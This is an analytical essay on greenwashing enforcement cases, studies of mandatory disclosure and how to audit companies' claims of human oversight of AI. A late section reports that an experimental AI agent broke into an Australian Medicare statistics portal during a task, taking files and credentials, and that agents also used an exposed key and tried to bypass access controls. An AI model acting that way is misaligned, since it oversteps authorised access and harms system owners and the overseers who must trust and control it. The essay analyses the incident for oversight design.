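In 2018 Goldman Sachs Asset Management adopted a rule requiring analysts to complete an ESG questionnaire about a company before buying its securities for certain ESG products. The answers produced a score. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, L.P.* (2022), Goldman's promotional material stated that the questionnaire informed the choice of stocks and helped determine how much of each to hold. Goldman sent this material to at least 57 organisations, mainly intermediaries such as advisers and brokers.

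Goldman created the portfolio of its emerging markets ESG fund on 31 May 2018. By 24 August analysts had completed questionnaires for only 34 of its 79 holdings. They finished some of the rest in November and never completed two. For another product, the team hardly started the questionnaires until January 2020, almost two years after Goldman had begun describing them to outsiders. Some staff thought the questionnaire was optional, and others thought they could fill it in after buying.

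The dates proved that the scores could not have guided those purchases, so the SEC did not need to decide whether any of the 79 companies was good for the environment. It charged Goldman only with failing to adopt and follow adequate procedures, and Goldman paid $4 million. The SEC did not accuse Goldman of ignoring ESG, since analysts had researched the companies in other, less consistent ways.

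The harm to outside investors was probably small, because the emerging markets fund's only shareholder until 2019 was a Goldman affiliate, and analysts had completed nearly all the questionnaires by January 2019. Goldman also broke its own rules by not storing completed questionnaires centrally, which delayed the SEC's investigation.

### DWS and the policy on its website

DWS, a fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, told clients that its analysts had to include important ESG matters in their valuations, recommendations and research reports. It published this policy on its US website in January 2019. That December it paid for a magazine interview titled "When ESG is in your DNA", in which a senior manager claimed that every investment team used the company's ESG rating software to make decisions. DWS's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published version still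 said "every", according to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023).

DWS had no reliable way of knowing whether analysts followed the policy. In 2018 and 2019 its ESG integration team consisted of one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional checks. The research report template had no required field for the ESG factors an analyst had considered. Some senior portfolio managers did not know the policy existed.

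In late 2020 a larger team checked a sample of that year's research notes. About 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds and other fixed-income investments mentioned ESG criteria. DWS left the policy on its website and did not correct what it told prospective clients.

An analyst could have considered ESG factors without writing them down. DWS made a similar point in its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, noting that the SEC had not found that staff failed to integrate ESG factors, only that the company lacked procedures to document it consistently. That is a fair reading of the order, but DWS still paid $19 million in September 2023. The $25 million total in the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) includes $6 million for unrelated anti-money-laundering failures.

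Desiree Fixler, DWS's former head of sustainability, made the case public. She joined in 2020, lost her job in March 2021 and voiced her concerns that August, according to Morningstar. Peters & Peters' *German prosecutors fine DWS €25 million over greenwashing* (2025) records her allegation that the 2020 annual report overstated the company's ESG credentials. In May 2022 about 50 German officials searched the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank, as Hetzner (2022) reported, and DWS's chief executive lost his job.

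In April 2025 Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million. DWS had claimed to be a "leader" in ESG and had called ESG "an integral part of our DNA", which the prosecutors said did not match reality, according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". An ordinary investor could not have checked either phrase, but prosecutors can search a company's offices, so vague wording does not always protect a company from them.

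### Six other fund managers

BNY Mellon made a promise much like Goldman's, telling some firms that each security "must have" an ESG quality review before purchase. Fike and colleagues write that its compliance staff did not know until March 2020 that some securities had no such review. The SEC (2022) found that BNY Mellon had misled investors for more than three years. WisdomTree bought data to identify fossil fuel and tobacco companies and knew that the data had gaps, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Adviser for Failing to Adhere to Its Own Investment Criteria* (2025).

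Invesco advertised how much of its parent company's money was "ESG integrated", but the SEC (2024) found that it had no written policy defining the term. Senior staff had warned against counting passive (index) funds, but Invesco continued to do so (Simpson Thacher, *Adviser Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations*, 2025).

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) took its cases to court. Mercer admitted making misleading statements in what ASIC (2024) called a landmark case, and PS News (2024) listed the excluded companies Mercer had held. Mi3 reported that Vanguard admitted most of the allegations about a bond fund, much of which had not been screened. ASIC sought a penalty of A$21.6 million from Vanguard, according to Ashurst, but the court ordered A$12.9 million. The court found in June 2024 that Active Super had broken the law, and the following year it set the penalty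 at A$10.5 million (ASIC, *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty*, 2025).

| Manager | Claim | Evidence against it | Penalty | Assets concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon (2022) | All investments in certain funds had an ESG quality review | 67 of 185 investments had none when bought | $1.5 million | Certain funds at a firm managing over $380 billion |
| WisdomTree (2024) | Three funds excluded fossil fuel and tobacco companies | The funds held coal, gas and tobacco-retail companies | $4 million | Three funds, closed in February 2024 |
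| Invesco (2024) | 70–94% of its parent company's assets were ESG integrated | The figure included passive funds that ignored ESG | $17.5 million | Passive funds made up about a third of the reported assets |
| Mercer (2024) | Seven pension options excluded certain industries | Holdings included 15 fossil fuel, 15 alcohol and 19 gambling companies | A$11.3 million | Seven options in a trust of about A$65 billion |
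| Vanguard (2024) | An "ethically conscious" bond fund screened issuers | About 74% of the fund by value had no screening | A$12.9 million | One fund of over A$1 billion |
| Active Super (2025) | ESG screens eliminated or restricted certain investments | The fund held such investments | A$10.5 million | One pension fund |

### Records mattered more than sustainability

The SEC used internal records to check whether staff at Goldman, BNY Mellon and DWS had done what the firms promised. WisdomTree, Mercer and Active Super had promised to exclude or restrict certain investments, so regulators could check their holdings. None of these checks required a regulator to judge how sustainable a fund was. The law firm Stradley Ronon (2022) notes that the SEC did not allege that BNY Mellon's missing reviews had materially changed what the fund held.

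This makes cases easier to win but leaves a large gap. If Goldman's analysts had completed every questionnaire on time and bought the same shares, the SEC would probably have had no case.

Precise promises also create more risk for the company making them. DWS's own checks of its research notes produced some of the evidence against it. A cynical manager might conclude that it is safer to promise little and check nothing. The SEC's requirement for written procedures partly counters this incentive in a way that a law punishing only false statements would not. The SEC faulted DWS for inadequate monitoring and Invesco for never defining its main term, and it gave DWS credit for improving its controls.

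### Whether the penalties deter

A penalty that is large for one fund can be trivial for another. The table uses an illustrative annual fee of 0.5% for each manager, but real fees vary.

| Manager | Assets | Penalty | Share of assets | Time needed to earn it in fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | $238 million | $4 million | 1.7% | 3.4 years |
| Vanguard | A$1 billion | A$12.9 million | 1.3% | 2.6 years |
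| DWS, US penalty only | $70 billion | $19 million | 0.03% | 20 days |

Invesco had more to gain than any of them. In 2019 its ESG team estimated that clients with at least $370 billion might leave, and the company concluded that integrating ESG was commercially important. Nobody knows how many clients stayed because of the overstated percentage, but at the same assumed fee, keeping 1% of that money would bring in $18.5 million a year, more than the whole penalty.

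Fines are only part of the cost. DWS's shares lost more than a tenth of their value in one day in August 2021, after news of a US investigation, so shareholders lost far more than the two later fines combined. DWS had already set aside money for the German fine before it arrived, and ESG Dive reported that the company expected no effect on that quarter's results.

Savers may be less responsive than shareholders. Mercer's pension trust grew from about 850,000 members and A$65 billion in April 2023 (Ashurst, *Sustainable investment options and exclusions*, 2024) to over a million members and almost A$80 billion by 2026 (ASIC, 2026). A mass departure from Mercer is therefore unlikely, but withdrawals from the seven sustainable options could have gone unseen because these totals cover the whole trust. Rising markets or new contributions could also account for the growth in assets.

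Penalties also tend to come too late for savers to act on them. WisdomTree closed its three funds eight months before the SEC announced its case. Goldman had been completing its questionnaires properly for more than two and a half years when it paid its penalty.

DWS might have escaped notice for longer without Fixler. But she lost her case in the Frankfurt labour court, and the German fine came more than three and a half years after she spoke out, which gives other potential whistleblowers little encouragement. Regulators can also find false claims themselves. The case that led to BNY Mellon's penalty began when SEC staff examined the company.

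The chance of being caught also depends on politics. The SEC formed a Climate and ESG Task Force in March 2021 (SEC, 2022) but disbanded it about a month before the WisdomTree case, according to ESG Dive. The cases against WisdomTree and Invesco still went ahead in late 2024. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the rules on funds' ESG disclosures that it had proposed in 2022. The general ban on misleading clients remains, but it has little force if the regulator stops looking for violations.

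Past cases can influence companies that regulators never investigate. Arnold & Porter's *ESG, Whistleblowing, and Compliance Programs* (2023) presented the DWS order as a guide to what the SEC might examine next, and Fike and colleagues warned clients not to make ESG promises they could not keep. A manager can follow that advice by doing the reviews the company has promised or by no longer promising them.

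### AI washing and claims about people

The SEC brought its first well-known AI-washing cases in March 2024, against Delphia and Global Predictions. The two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to have predictive AI that did not exist, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI-washing*.

In two cases from 2025, companies had allegedly hidden human work. In January the SEC settled with Presto Automation over its claim that its drive-through ordering software removed the need for staff to take orders. Most orders still required human help. In April US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases that contractors were making by hand.

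All four cases were about what the AI could do, and none was about exaggerated claims of human oversight. This is probably because investors in these companies were paying for automation, so human labour made the product look worse. But a policyholder whose claim an AI might deny wants people involved in the decision, which gives the insurer a reason to exaggerate their involvement.

Four cases are too few to establish that no regulator has ever penalised a false claim of oversight. Hogan Lovells lists exaggerated claims about "responsible AI" governance as a legal risk but gives no example of a penalty for one. The lawsuit over Cigna's medical reviews comes closest, but it was brought by policyholders, not a regulator, and concerns the terms of their plans.

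The law firm expects a surge of AI-washing cases in the UK and would probably get work defending them. Investors there could have trouble suing over a false sentence in the insurer's annual report. They would have to show that they relied on it and that a director knew it was misleading, was reckless about its truth or dishonestly concealed something important. The SEC had to show only negligence in its case against Goldman. A regulator might succeed in the UK even if investors couldn't, because British rules on communications with customers don't depend on what a director knew.

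### Records for the insurer's claim

The Advisers Act would not cover the insurer's claims handling, so the insurer's regulator would need a similar duty in insurance or consumer law. It would also need records that could contradict each part of the insurer's statement.

| Part of the statement | Record to keep | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers open the full file before each denial | Times when the handler opened the file and the insurer sent the letter | Letters sent before anyone opened the file |
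| They spend an average of 12 minutes on each file | Time actively spent on each file, and staff rosters | Too few working hours for 100,000 reviews |
| They can overturn a denial without a manager's approval | Every override, anyone who approved it, and instructions to staff | Managers blocking or reversing overrides |
| They caught 130 of 200 planted errors | A list of the errors, fixed before the test, and each handler's decision | Errors dropped from the list afterwards |

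The first row works like the Goldman case, in which dates were enough. If an inspector drew 185 denials at random and found that handlers had not opened 67 of the files, the same proportion as at BNY Mellon, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 43%, or roughly 29,000 to 43,000 unopened files a year.

The insurer might avoid such a finding by keeping no records, so the law should treat a failure to keep logs as a violation in itself. It should also require the insurer to compare its statement with the logs at least once a year and correct the statement promptly if the two don't match. DWS had the results of its own check in late 2020 but left its policy online.

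The penalty must also exceed what the insurer saves by skipping reviews. Reviewing 100,000 denials at 12 minutes each takes 20,000 hours a year, or $1 million at $50 an hour. If the insurer had a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million for each year of skipped reviews. A fine of $400,000, which is what Delphia and Global Predictions paid in total, would be less than the cost of five months of reviews.

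## Testing whether mandatory disclosure changes conduct

An insurer that fears a fine for a false statement about human review can review more denials or say less about them. A law that makes every insurer publish its results prevents it from saying less, but doesn't guarantee that handlers will catch more errors. When a disclosure rule changes what companies do, and not just what they report, economists call the changes real effects. They have measured such effects for greenhouse gases, local pollution and mine accidents.

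### How difference-in-differences works

Emissions can fall after a reporting rule for unrelated reasons, such as a recession or cheaper gas. The difference-in-differences method accounts for this by comparing the change in emissions at companies that must report with the change at similar companies that don't have to. The figures here are invented and show average emissions in thousands of tonnes.

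| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that must report | 200 | 176 | −12% |
| Companies that need not | 150 | 144 | −4% |

effect of the rule = −12% − (−4%) = −8 percentage points

Someone who looked only at the reporting companies would credit the rule with the whole 12%. Comparing the two groups only after the rule took effect might suggest that it had done harm, because the reporting companies still emit more.

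The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed at similar rates in earlier years. The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group, which is untrue if companies respond by moving production from one group to the other.

### Company totals in Britain

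Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. Direct emissions from the UK companies' European sites fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

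The rule added little new information about these sites. Each already reported its emissions to a public register under the EU's emissions trading system, but before the rule, readers had to find out who owned each site and add up the figures themselves.

The UK companies kept their emissions down for about two years, and then the gap between the groups closed. Companies with more sites, more sectors and more of their emissions abroad made smaller cuts.

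Because every company covered by the rule was British, some other British event in 2013 could have caused part of the fall. The same regulations also introduced wider environmental reporting. The two groups' emissions followed similar paths in the three years before the rule, but the similarity was less clear in earlier years. When Downar and colleagues used only the later pre-rule years as the baseline, the estimated reduction ranged from about 5% to 10%.

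### Plant-level reporting in the United States

Large American industrial plants began measuring their greenhouse gas emissions for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2010, but the agency published the first figures only in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) uses this delay to separate the effect of publishing emissions from the effect of measuring them. After publication, American plants cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian plants, which were already reporting under Canada's rules. Tomar found no significant fall while plants were only measuring their emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA. This second result is less certain because it relies on estimates of the plants' emissions in 2008 and 2009.

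Tomar attributes the reduction to benchmarking, in which managers use competitors' figures to judge their own plants. In 2012, the plants that cut emissions most were those with high emissions compared with their neighbours in the newly released 2010 data. How a plant compared in the 2011 data, which its competitors could not yet see, did not predict its cuts. The gap between high and low emitters in the same industry also narrowed. Similarly, an insurer whose handlers catch 40% of planted errors may not realise this is poor until it reads that its competitors catch 70%.

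Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Plants in states whose senators supported climate legislation made cuts about 5% larger, which suggests that some companies hoped to avoid stricter laws.

Tomar's study left out power plants, where the results are less encouraging. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants above the reporting threshold of 25,000 tonnes a year with plants below it. Emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7% at the reporting plants relative to the others. But companies that owned both kinds of plant increased emission rates at the plants below the threshold by 25% to 56%. These companies appeared to have shifted production there, according to the NBER's summary of the study, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). The later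 journal version of the study reports that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

The shift also casts doubt on the 7% figure, because the smaller plants are the comparison group. If emission rates fell by 2% at the reporting plants and rose by 5% at the others, the estimated effect would still be 7 points. Some of the improvement was probably real, since NBER also reports that the large emitters were 55% more likely to switch to cleaner fuels than plants the rule did not cover.

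Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied companies covered by the same American programme and found that their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) improved more than other companies' did, but their absolute emissions did not. A company can therefore lower its carbon intensity without emitting less overall.

### Mine safety and Chinese pollution

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the US mine safety regulator already published these records. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared the affected mines with mines whose owners were not registered. In a 2016 draft, they estimated that safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11%. Woody's commentary on the research, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives the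 number of registered owners as 151 and the fall in injuries as 13%. The mines also became less productive, probably because of the extra safety.

Share prices and investment fund holdings suggest that investors became more aware of safety problems after the change. Few investors would search a mine regulator's database, but many read financial reports.

In 2008 China required some listed companies to report on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. The rule applied to companies in two stock indices, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen (HKUST, *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits*, 2019). *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) found that these companies became less profitable relative to others, although the rule did not require them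 to spend money on CSR. Wastewater and sulphur dioxide pollution also fell in the cities most affected by the rule.

The pollution figures are for whole cities, so they can't show that the reporting companies made the cuts. The data cover 2006 to 2011, and the global financial crisis in those years may have affected some cities' factories more than others. Still, the study found both lower profits and cleaner cities, as one would expect if companies had paid to reduce pollution.

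A later Chinese rule required some companies to report what they contributed to reducing poverty. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, by Jiang, Kang and colleagues, found that the rule led these companies to spend more on reducing poverty but also to pollute more, especially if they were short of money or faced strong competition. An insurer that had to publish only its handlers' catch rate might similarly hire more handlers but spend less on appeals, and so answer them more slowly.

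*Corporate Social Responsibility, Production, and Environment* (Fujisaki, 2026) found better environmental ratings and lower carbon emissions after Indonesia made CSR compulsory for companies in industries related to natural resources. But Indonesia both required these companies to carry out CSR and encouraged more disclosure, so the study can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

### Whether emissions fell only on paper

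Companies could have reported lower emissions without polluting less. They might have falsified their figures, moved dirty production elsewhere or simply produced less.

Falsification is the least likely explanation in the British study. Downar and colleagues used emissions figures that accredited outside verifiers had checked under the trading system, using the same methods before and after the rule. Companies already had a reason to understate those figures, because lower emissions meant buying fewer permits. Understatement could explain the result only if UK companies began understating more when the rule took effect, since constant understatement would be present in both periods.

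American plants certify their own reports. The EPA runs electronic checks and can impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but Tomar notes that it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. Benchmarking does not rule out falsification either, because a plant that looks bad beside its competitors has the most to gain from false figures. Companies' accounts provide better evidence. Capital spending at the American companies rose by 2.5% of assets relative to Canadian companies, which is consistent with their having bought cleaner equipment.

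Tomar also tested whether companies had moved production abroad. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the cuts, which were concentrated in industries that cannot easily move, such as cement. Downar's team could not rule out a shift to sites outside Europe. It also measured only direct emissions, so a factory that closed its own generator and bought electricity would appear cleaner even if the power station burned the same fuel. *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions*, a conference paper by Tan, Luo and Su covering several countries, found that emissions from purchased energy and supply chains fell too. It concluded that the improvement was genuine, but supply chain figures are often estimates.

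Emissions in the British study fell by about 10% relative to sales, so lower production does not explain the result well. In the American study, carbon intensity fell by about 7%, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when Tomar included all the control variables.

The mine study has an advantage over both, because government inspectors issue the citations and an owner can't reduce them by changing what it reports. The fall in pollution in Gujarat is stronger evidence still, because it was measured independently in a randomised experiment.

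### What the effective rules had in common

The British, American and mine safety rules all required numbers that meant the same thing at every company. A tonne of carbon dioxide or a safety citation leaves much less room for interpretation than a "commitment to sustainability". Readers could also compare each company with others in the same business.

Publishing details about individual plants helped in the United States, where managers could compare one cement works with another. It was not essential in Britain, where the details were already public and emissions fell after companies had to publish a total. An insurer should probably publish both an overall figure and one for each department, because a good average could conceal a department that approves every denial, while customers would find separate figures for 30 departments hard to use.

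The audience that mattered also seems to have varied, with investors important for mines, and competitors and legislators for American factories. HKUST's explanation for China is that CSR reports gave government watchdogs and campaigners a way to press companies for improvements. China's rule required much more than publishing one number, so descriptive reports may sometimes change conduct if powerful officials read them.

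The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 shows how little a law on descriptive reporting can require. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The Act suggests topics but requires no figures, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. An independent review for the government in 2019 cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all.

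Poor compliance makes a large effect on working conditions unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Some companies may have found and removed abusive suppliers while preparing their statements. Nobody has reliable counts of forced labour at each company's suppliers before and after 2015, so researchers can't study forced labour the way they studied emissions. Research on human oversight of AI will have the same problem unless regulators start measuring oversight before they require companies to disclose it.

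Published studies may also overstate how well disclosure works, because rules are easiest to study when they cover things that someone already measures. Christensen, Hail and Leuz's 2021 review of research on mandatory CSR reporting treats the design and enforcement of a standard as central to its effects. An 8% fall in emissions is therefore a poor guide to what a rule about AI oversight would achieve, but these studies show how to test such a rule.

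### A study of oversight disclosure

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether publishing catch rates makes claims handlers better at finding wrong denials. Independent auditors run the same seeded-error test at 40 insurers for a year, and the regulator keeps the results secret, even from the insurers. The regulator then publishes the results for 20 randomly chosen insurers, announces that it will publish their next results too, and has the auditors repeat the test at all 40.

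| Average share of planted errors caught | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insurers with published results | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| 20 insurers with secret results | 51% | 54% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of publication is 12 − 3, or 9 percentage points. Its precision depends mainly on the number of insurers. If changes in the catch rate typically vary between insurers by 10 points (one standard deviation), the 95% interval is:

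9 ± 1.96 × 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or roughly 3 to 15 points

With only ten insurers, five in each group, the margin of error would be at least 12 points, so the regulator could not distinguish the effect from zero. Planting more errors at each insurer would help only a little, because much of the variation would come from real differences in how insurers changed.

Random selection is better than a size threshold. Large insurers may have been improving faster than small ones anyway, and a threshold would tempt an insurance group to move difficult claims to a small subsidiary, as power companies shifted production to small plants. A group could also move claims between subsidiaries under random selection, so the regulator should assign all the companies in a group together.

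The other 20 insurers could still read the published results and learn what a good catch rate is. If they improved as well, the study would understate the effect of publication. Their customers would also have to wait a year for information that might help them, although the regulator could publish every insurer's results once the study ended.

An insurer's catch rate could improve without wrong denials falling if it installed a worse AI at the same time. The regulator should therefore also have experts re-judge a random sample of each insurer's final denials. Successful appeals to an outside body are a useful third measure, but they could rise only because publicity led more customers to appeal, so the regulator would also need the total numbers of denials and appeals.

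A law would have to require these records before publication begins, from the comparison group as well:

- Seeded-error results for at least one full year, and preferably two or three, so that researchers can check whether the groups were already on different paths
- The AI's original proposal, the handler's decision and the final outcome for every claim
- All denials, including those the insurer attributes to staff alone, in case it relabels AI decisions to keep them out of the test
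- The date of every change to the AI model, the number of handlers and the instructions they receive
- Every appeal, who decided it, how long it took and the result

Regulators could use the same method to study the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement, which first takes effect in December 2027. It will start on the same day across the EU, so the comparison group would have to come from outside the EU. Regulators would need to start testing reviewers in both places before then, because companies cannot work out afterwards how many planted errors their staff would have caught.

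## Where the comparison between sustainability and AI oversight holds and fails

Seeded errors, randomly assigned auditors and published catch rates are worth their cost only if companies' claims of human oversight are likely to go wrong in the way sustainability claims did. This argument relies on precedent, and each step needs its own evidence.

### The argument from precedent

1. Buyers cannot observe the quality that the company claims.
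2. The company gains by claiming it.
3. The words of the claim are loose enough to fit poor conduct.
4. The people who check the claim depend on the company.
5. Nobody outside measures the quality and corrects the checkers.
6. Therefore, claims drift away from conduct.

The conclusion describes a tendency, since some companies will do what they say even under all five conditions, and a few forest projects achieved more than they had claimed. But a company that does less than it claims under these conditions still gets the reward and saves money, which puts pressure on its careful competitors to do the same.

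Reforms can curb false reporting without removing all the conditions that encourage it. Gujarat's audit reform left factories with a strong incentive to look clean, but it took away their choice of auditor and added outside measurements, and most of the false reporting stopped.

### How well the premises fit AI oversight

Buyers can see less of AI oversight than of sustainability. Many funds publish their holdings, and satellites photograph forests, but a claims review leaves almost no trace outside the insurer except a letter. According to Saeri and colleagues, a company's internal handling of AI risks is hidden from regulators as well as researchers. It is also hidden from customers, but their claim is too strong for regulators that can demand records.

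The evidence that companies gain by claiming human oversight is weaker. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot*, describes a struggling shoe company whose share price rose 600% after it announced a vague plan to move into AI. Investors were paying for AI, not for human oversight of it. Dhanorkar also argues that the expected gains from AI washing far exceed the expected penalties, but gives no calculation. Invesco had an estimate of how much client money depended on ESG, but the evidence on human oversight includes no comparable figure. The clearest rewards are legal, since a company that can point to a human decision-maker may escape duties under the GDPR or the AI Act. If customers care little about human review, insurers will have less reason either to exaggerate it or to provide it.

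Oversight claims are loosely worded. Dhanorkar counts 84 sets of AI ethics principles and guidelines by 2019 and more than 200 by 2023, so a company can usually find one that suits its existing practice.

Checkers also depend on the companies they check, since nearly all current arrangements let the company choose its auditor. Some AI auditors run extensive tests, according to Dhanorkar, while others may review documents and accept the company's explanations. No public body routinely measures how many errors human reviewers catch. Four of the five premises therefore fit AI oversight well. The fifth, about reward, fits in some markets and is unproven in others.

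### What makes oversight easier to check

Forest developers had to predict their baseline, but the insurer can record part of its own by having its software log what the AI proposes before a handler sees the file.

Seeded errors are also cheap. The audit designed for the insurer adds 400 test files a year, which take handlers 80 hours at 12 minutes each. At $50 an hour, that costs $4,000, or 0.4% of the $1 million the insurer spends on reviewing denials. The auditor's fee and the preparation of realistic files would add to the cost. Forest offsets can't be tested this way, because an auditor can't insert a known amount of avoided clearing into a forest.

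Failures of AI oversight may also become public sooner than the inflation of carbon credits did. An AI agent's break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful test of how much sooner.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved files that were not public.

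The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
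| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The Hugging Face attack in July prompted OpenAI to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" from earlier months. During the review, OpenAI found evidence of the Medicare breach that had been in its logs since June. The government had not noticed the breach either. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that investigators would examine why government systems had missed it.

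OpenAI then waited about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, saying it was "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). During those weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach (Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026)). The government was responsible for some of the later delay, because the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

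OpenAI's account also changed. Its email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of that statement. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but officials who relied on the email would have been misinformed for 18 days.

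The government had a similar problem with three other public bodies whose websites the agents had used. Marles called those interactions "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key at one of the bodies and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at another.

The harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that its model had reached anyone's medical records. Even a 97-day delay is short by the standards of sustainability, where the public did not learn until 2022 that Goldman Sachs had failed to complete questionnaires in 2018. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days after it ended, but Hugging Face was reporting an attack on itself, whereas the Australian government learned of its breach from the company responsible.

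The insurer's mistakes would be closer to the Medicare case. A wrongly denied claim triggers no alert, and a policyholder who accepts the denial will never report it, so people will have to look for these failures to find them.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the June break-in and called staff in for urgent review. Outsiders cannot verify this oversight disclosure, but an independent evaluator could test it by simulating the break-in among ordinary training runs, without warning staff, and timing their response.

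### What makes oversight harder to check

Human oversight has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A catch rate depends on how hard the planted errors are. A team of handlers that catches 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones scores 65% if half the planted errors are easy, but 50% if only a fifth are. Two insurers' results are comparable only if both draw their test files from a common stock, which a regulator would have to build and keep secret. Catching a wrongly refused $50 blood test also counts the same as catching a wrongly refused operation, unless the auditor weights the errors by the harm they do.

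AI systems change faster than the forests behind carbon offsets. If the insurer runs one model all year, 200 planted errors measure a 65% catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. If it changes the model every quarter, each model gets only 50 planted errors, and the margin grows to about 13 points. A new model may also make mistakes unlike those the auditor planted, so a good score in March may be weak evidence of the catch rate in October. The insurer could repeat the full test after each major change, for about another $4,000 in handlers' time.

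Reviewers may gradually lose the skill to judge a claim themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that firms and workers will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task. A handler hired in 2030 may never have decided a claim without first seeing the AI's proposal. The insurer could have handlers decide a small random share of claims unaided, which would keep them in practice and show whether their judgement was getting worse. Auditors would be affected too, because the experts they need to confirm that a planted denial is wrong come from the same profession. No measurements of claims handlers yet support this forecast of declining skill.

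The AI company also owns the logs. Researchers could study satellite images without Verra's permission, but only OpenAI could search its own training runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a blog post relaying reporting by the Guardian, describes a parliamentary hearing on 6 October at which Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. This may well be true, but the committee had no transcripts of its own to check it against.

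As a partial remedy, the insurer could send its regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches the log if anyone edits it afterwards. The regulator could then detect tampering without holding customers' files, though it could not detect a review that the software never recorded.

### Who expects AI to repeat the ESG record

Dhanorkar expects AI washing to outgrow greenwashing. He thinks ESG had better outside verification, because bodies such as the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes reporting standards, work with networks of independent firms that check companies' data. He is probably right that more such firms exist for sustainability than for AI. But verifiers can be inaccurate, as Verra's approved auditors showed, and Dhanorkar himself calls third-party audits far from perfect.

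His stronger argument is that corporate sustainability took more than 25 years to get from its first framework to mandatory standards, and AI is moving much faster. Political support can also collapse. By 2023 American state legislators had introduced over 150 bills to discourage ESG, and large financial firms such as BlackRock and JP Morgan have since retreated from climate commitments. The EU's reporting directive, his main example of compulsory reporting, shows the same risk. He credits it with covering more than 50,000 companies, but the EU had excluded most of them three months before his article appeared.

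Saeri and colleagues are more hopeful and treat climate disclosure as a model for AI. Companies first reported in inconsistent formats, researchers collected and compared the reports, a task force proposed a common framework, and governments then made reporting compulsory. They think AI disclosure is early in this sequence, with its most developed framework, the Hiroshima process, still voluntary and unverified. They cite the 8% fall in British companies' emissions as evidence that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. The study supports this, but the effect faded after about two years, and every company measured emissions in the same way. Making today's oversight disclosures compulsory would produce more descriptions of committees rather than comparable measurements. Saeri and colleagues also warn that companies may disclose a risk as "symbolic compliance" without managing it.

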